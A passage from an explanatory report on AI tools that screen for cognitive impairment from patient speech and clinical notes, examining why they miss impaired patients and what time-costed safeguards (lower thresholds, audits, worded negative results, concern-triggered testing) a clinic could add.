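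Depression, hearing loss and fatigue can cause errors in both directions. These examples are based on what the software measures, and a clinic would have to find out how often each occurs:

| Condition | How an unimpaired person could get a high score | How an impaired person could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | She speaks slowly and pauses for a long time | Her physician blames a correct high score on her mood |
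| Hearing loss | She mishears the question and gives an answer that doesn't fit | Her daughter repeats the questions and helps with the answers, and the software counts the daughter's speech as hers |
| Fatigue | She hesitates more at the end of a tiring day | The recording catches her at her best time of day |

A developer could reduce false alarms among depressed patients by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more people with dementia. Asking patients a few questions about mood, sleep and hearing would usually work better, because the answers could help explain both high and low scores.

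### Software that reads clinical notes

Software can search clinicians' notes, as well as speech, for missed cases. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system that the American hospital group developed to read these notes. One language-model agent decides whether the notes contain signs of cognitive decline. Four others examine its mistakes and revise its instructions. The study used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients.

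Sensitivity was 91% in the balanced set of cases used to refine the agents' instructions, but 62% in a separate set in which 33% of cases were positive. Specificity in the second set was 98%. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), from the research group that built the system, attributes the drop in sensitivity to the lower share of positive cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding negative cases does not change sensitivity. The positive cases in the second set may have been harder, or the agents may have fitted their instructions too closely to the first set.

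An expert then reviewed the cases in which the system and the original human reviewers disagreed, and sided with the system in 58% of them, according to Mass General Brigham. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that the expert sided with the system in seven (44%) of the 16 cases it had apparently missed. Sixteen misses at a sensitivity of 62% imply about 42 positive cases, of which the system found 26. If the seven were not really positive, sensitivity would be 26 out of 35, or about 74%.

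However, the expert's agreement doesn't show that those seven patients were well. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the system often did not flag patients whose notes didn't describe memory problems or confusion, even when a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. That may be a reasonable reading of the notes, but an impaired patient would still be missed.

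A physician's notes could help identify someone like Ruth, because he might record that she had paid some bills twice. A system that analyses notes would then miss different people from one that analyses speech. But if a low risk score from the speech system led the physician to write "memory normal for her age", the notes system would treat his mistake as evidence that she was well.

### Whether missed cases have harmed patients

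The studies of clinic visits, multilingual recordings and clinical notes do not document harm to any patient from a missed case, but this is not evidence that negative results are safe, because the studies were not designed to measure harm. They compared the software's output with existing labels or test scores, and no clinician used it to make decisions about care. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow patients with negative results and find out how many had a delayed diagnosis because of them. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 scoping review, finds only limited evidence on how such tools fit into clinical work.

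### Safeguards for negative results

The table estimates how much time several safeguards would take at a clinic with 1,000 patients if the software performed as it did in Chicago. In that case, the software would leave about 575 patients unflagged, about 60 of whom would be impaired. Each cognitive test takes ten minutes.

| Safeguard | Extra cost | Extra impaired patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, or an "uncertain" result that always leads to a test | 185 tests (31 hours), including about 155 false alarms | About 29 |
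| Refusing recordings under 20 seconds and testing those patients | About 128 tests (21 hours) | Depends on who has short recordings |
| A written negative result for every unflagged patient | 48 minutes, at five seconds each | Depends on whether physicians act on it |
| A second recording for unflagged patients | About 230 tests (38 hours), including about 190 false alarms | At most about 41 |
| A test whenever the patient, family or physician is concerned | Little or none beyond current practice | People like Ruth |
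| An audit of 100 negative results | 100 tests (17 hours) | About 10 |

The estimate for a lower threshold uses the New York sensitivity and specificity because the AUC was the same in both cities. The clinic would need about an hour of testing for each additional impaired patient it found, not counting the worry that false alarms cause or the full assessments that follow. According to Psychiatric News, only 16% of flags would be correct even at the original threshold in a clinic where 10% of patients were impaired.

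An "uncertain" category has the same effect as a lower threshold if every uncertain result leads to a test. It can save time if the physician first asks about daily life and tests only some of these patients, but it does harm if she treats "uncertain" as "probably fine". *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes an experiment in which early chatbots could answer "Unsure" when they classified picture descriptions. GPT-4 answered "Unsure" for 20 of 35 people with Alzheimer's disease with one prompt and 18 with another, so more than half of them would have depended on what a clinician did next.

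Rejecting poor recordings prevents some obvious mistakes. Haghbin and colleagues found 22 recordings in their collection that contained only the clinician's voice. Software that scored them would have judged the patients by the clinician's speech. A clinic that rejected such recordings would have to repeat about 11 for every 1,000 patients. A 20-second minimum would require many more repeats, because about 13% of the recordings in that collection were shorter. The minimum would also need to count only the patient's speech, since a long recording can contain very little of it.

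A written negative result gives the physician something to question. For the clinic in this example, it could read:

> **The software raised no alert from this visit.** It analysed 14 minutes of the patient's speech and did not test her memory. Of every 100 patients without an alert at this clinic, about 10 have cognitive impairment.

This wording is much less reassuring than "No impairment detected", and it distinguishes a negative result from a failed recording. But physicians who see it after more than half of their visits may stop reading it, so it can't replace a rule about whom to test.

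Repeating the speech test helps only if the first error was partly due to chance, such as a bad recording or an unusually good day. The table assumes that the errors in the two recordings are unrelated, which is optimistic. Ruth would probably speak just as fluently the second time, and two low scores could reassure her physician even more. Repeating the test after a year is more useful for people whose impairment is getting worse, but it delays their diagnosis by a year.

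Testing patients whenever there is a concern, whatever their score, would help Ruth the most for the least effort. According to Colonel and colleagues, primary care physicians already tend to assess cognition when a patient has a specific complaint, so they would mainly need to keep doing so. But patients who don't notice their own decline and have no relative to report it would still depend on the software or on their physician's observations.

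An audit estimates how many impaired patients the other safeguards miss. The clinic would choose 100 unflagged patients at random and give each a cognitive test. If ten were impaired, the true share among unflagged patients could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. That range is wide, but the audit could still detect a serious failure, such as a threshold that misses most impaired patients after a change of microphone. To learn whether the software misses Spanish speakers or people over 80 more often than other patients, the clinic would have to audit enough patients from each group.
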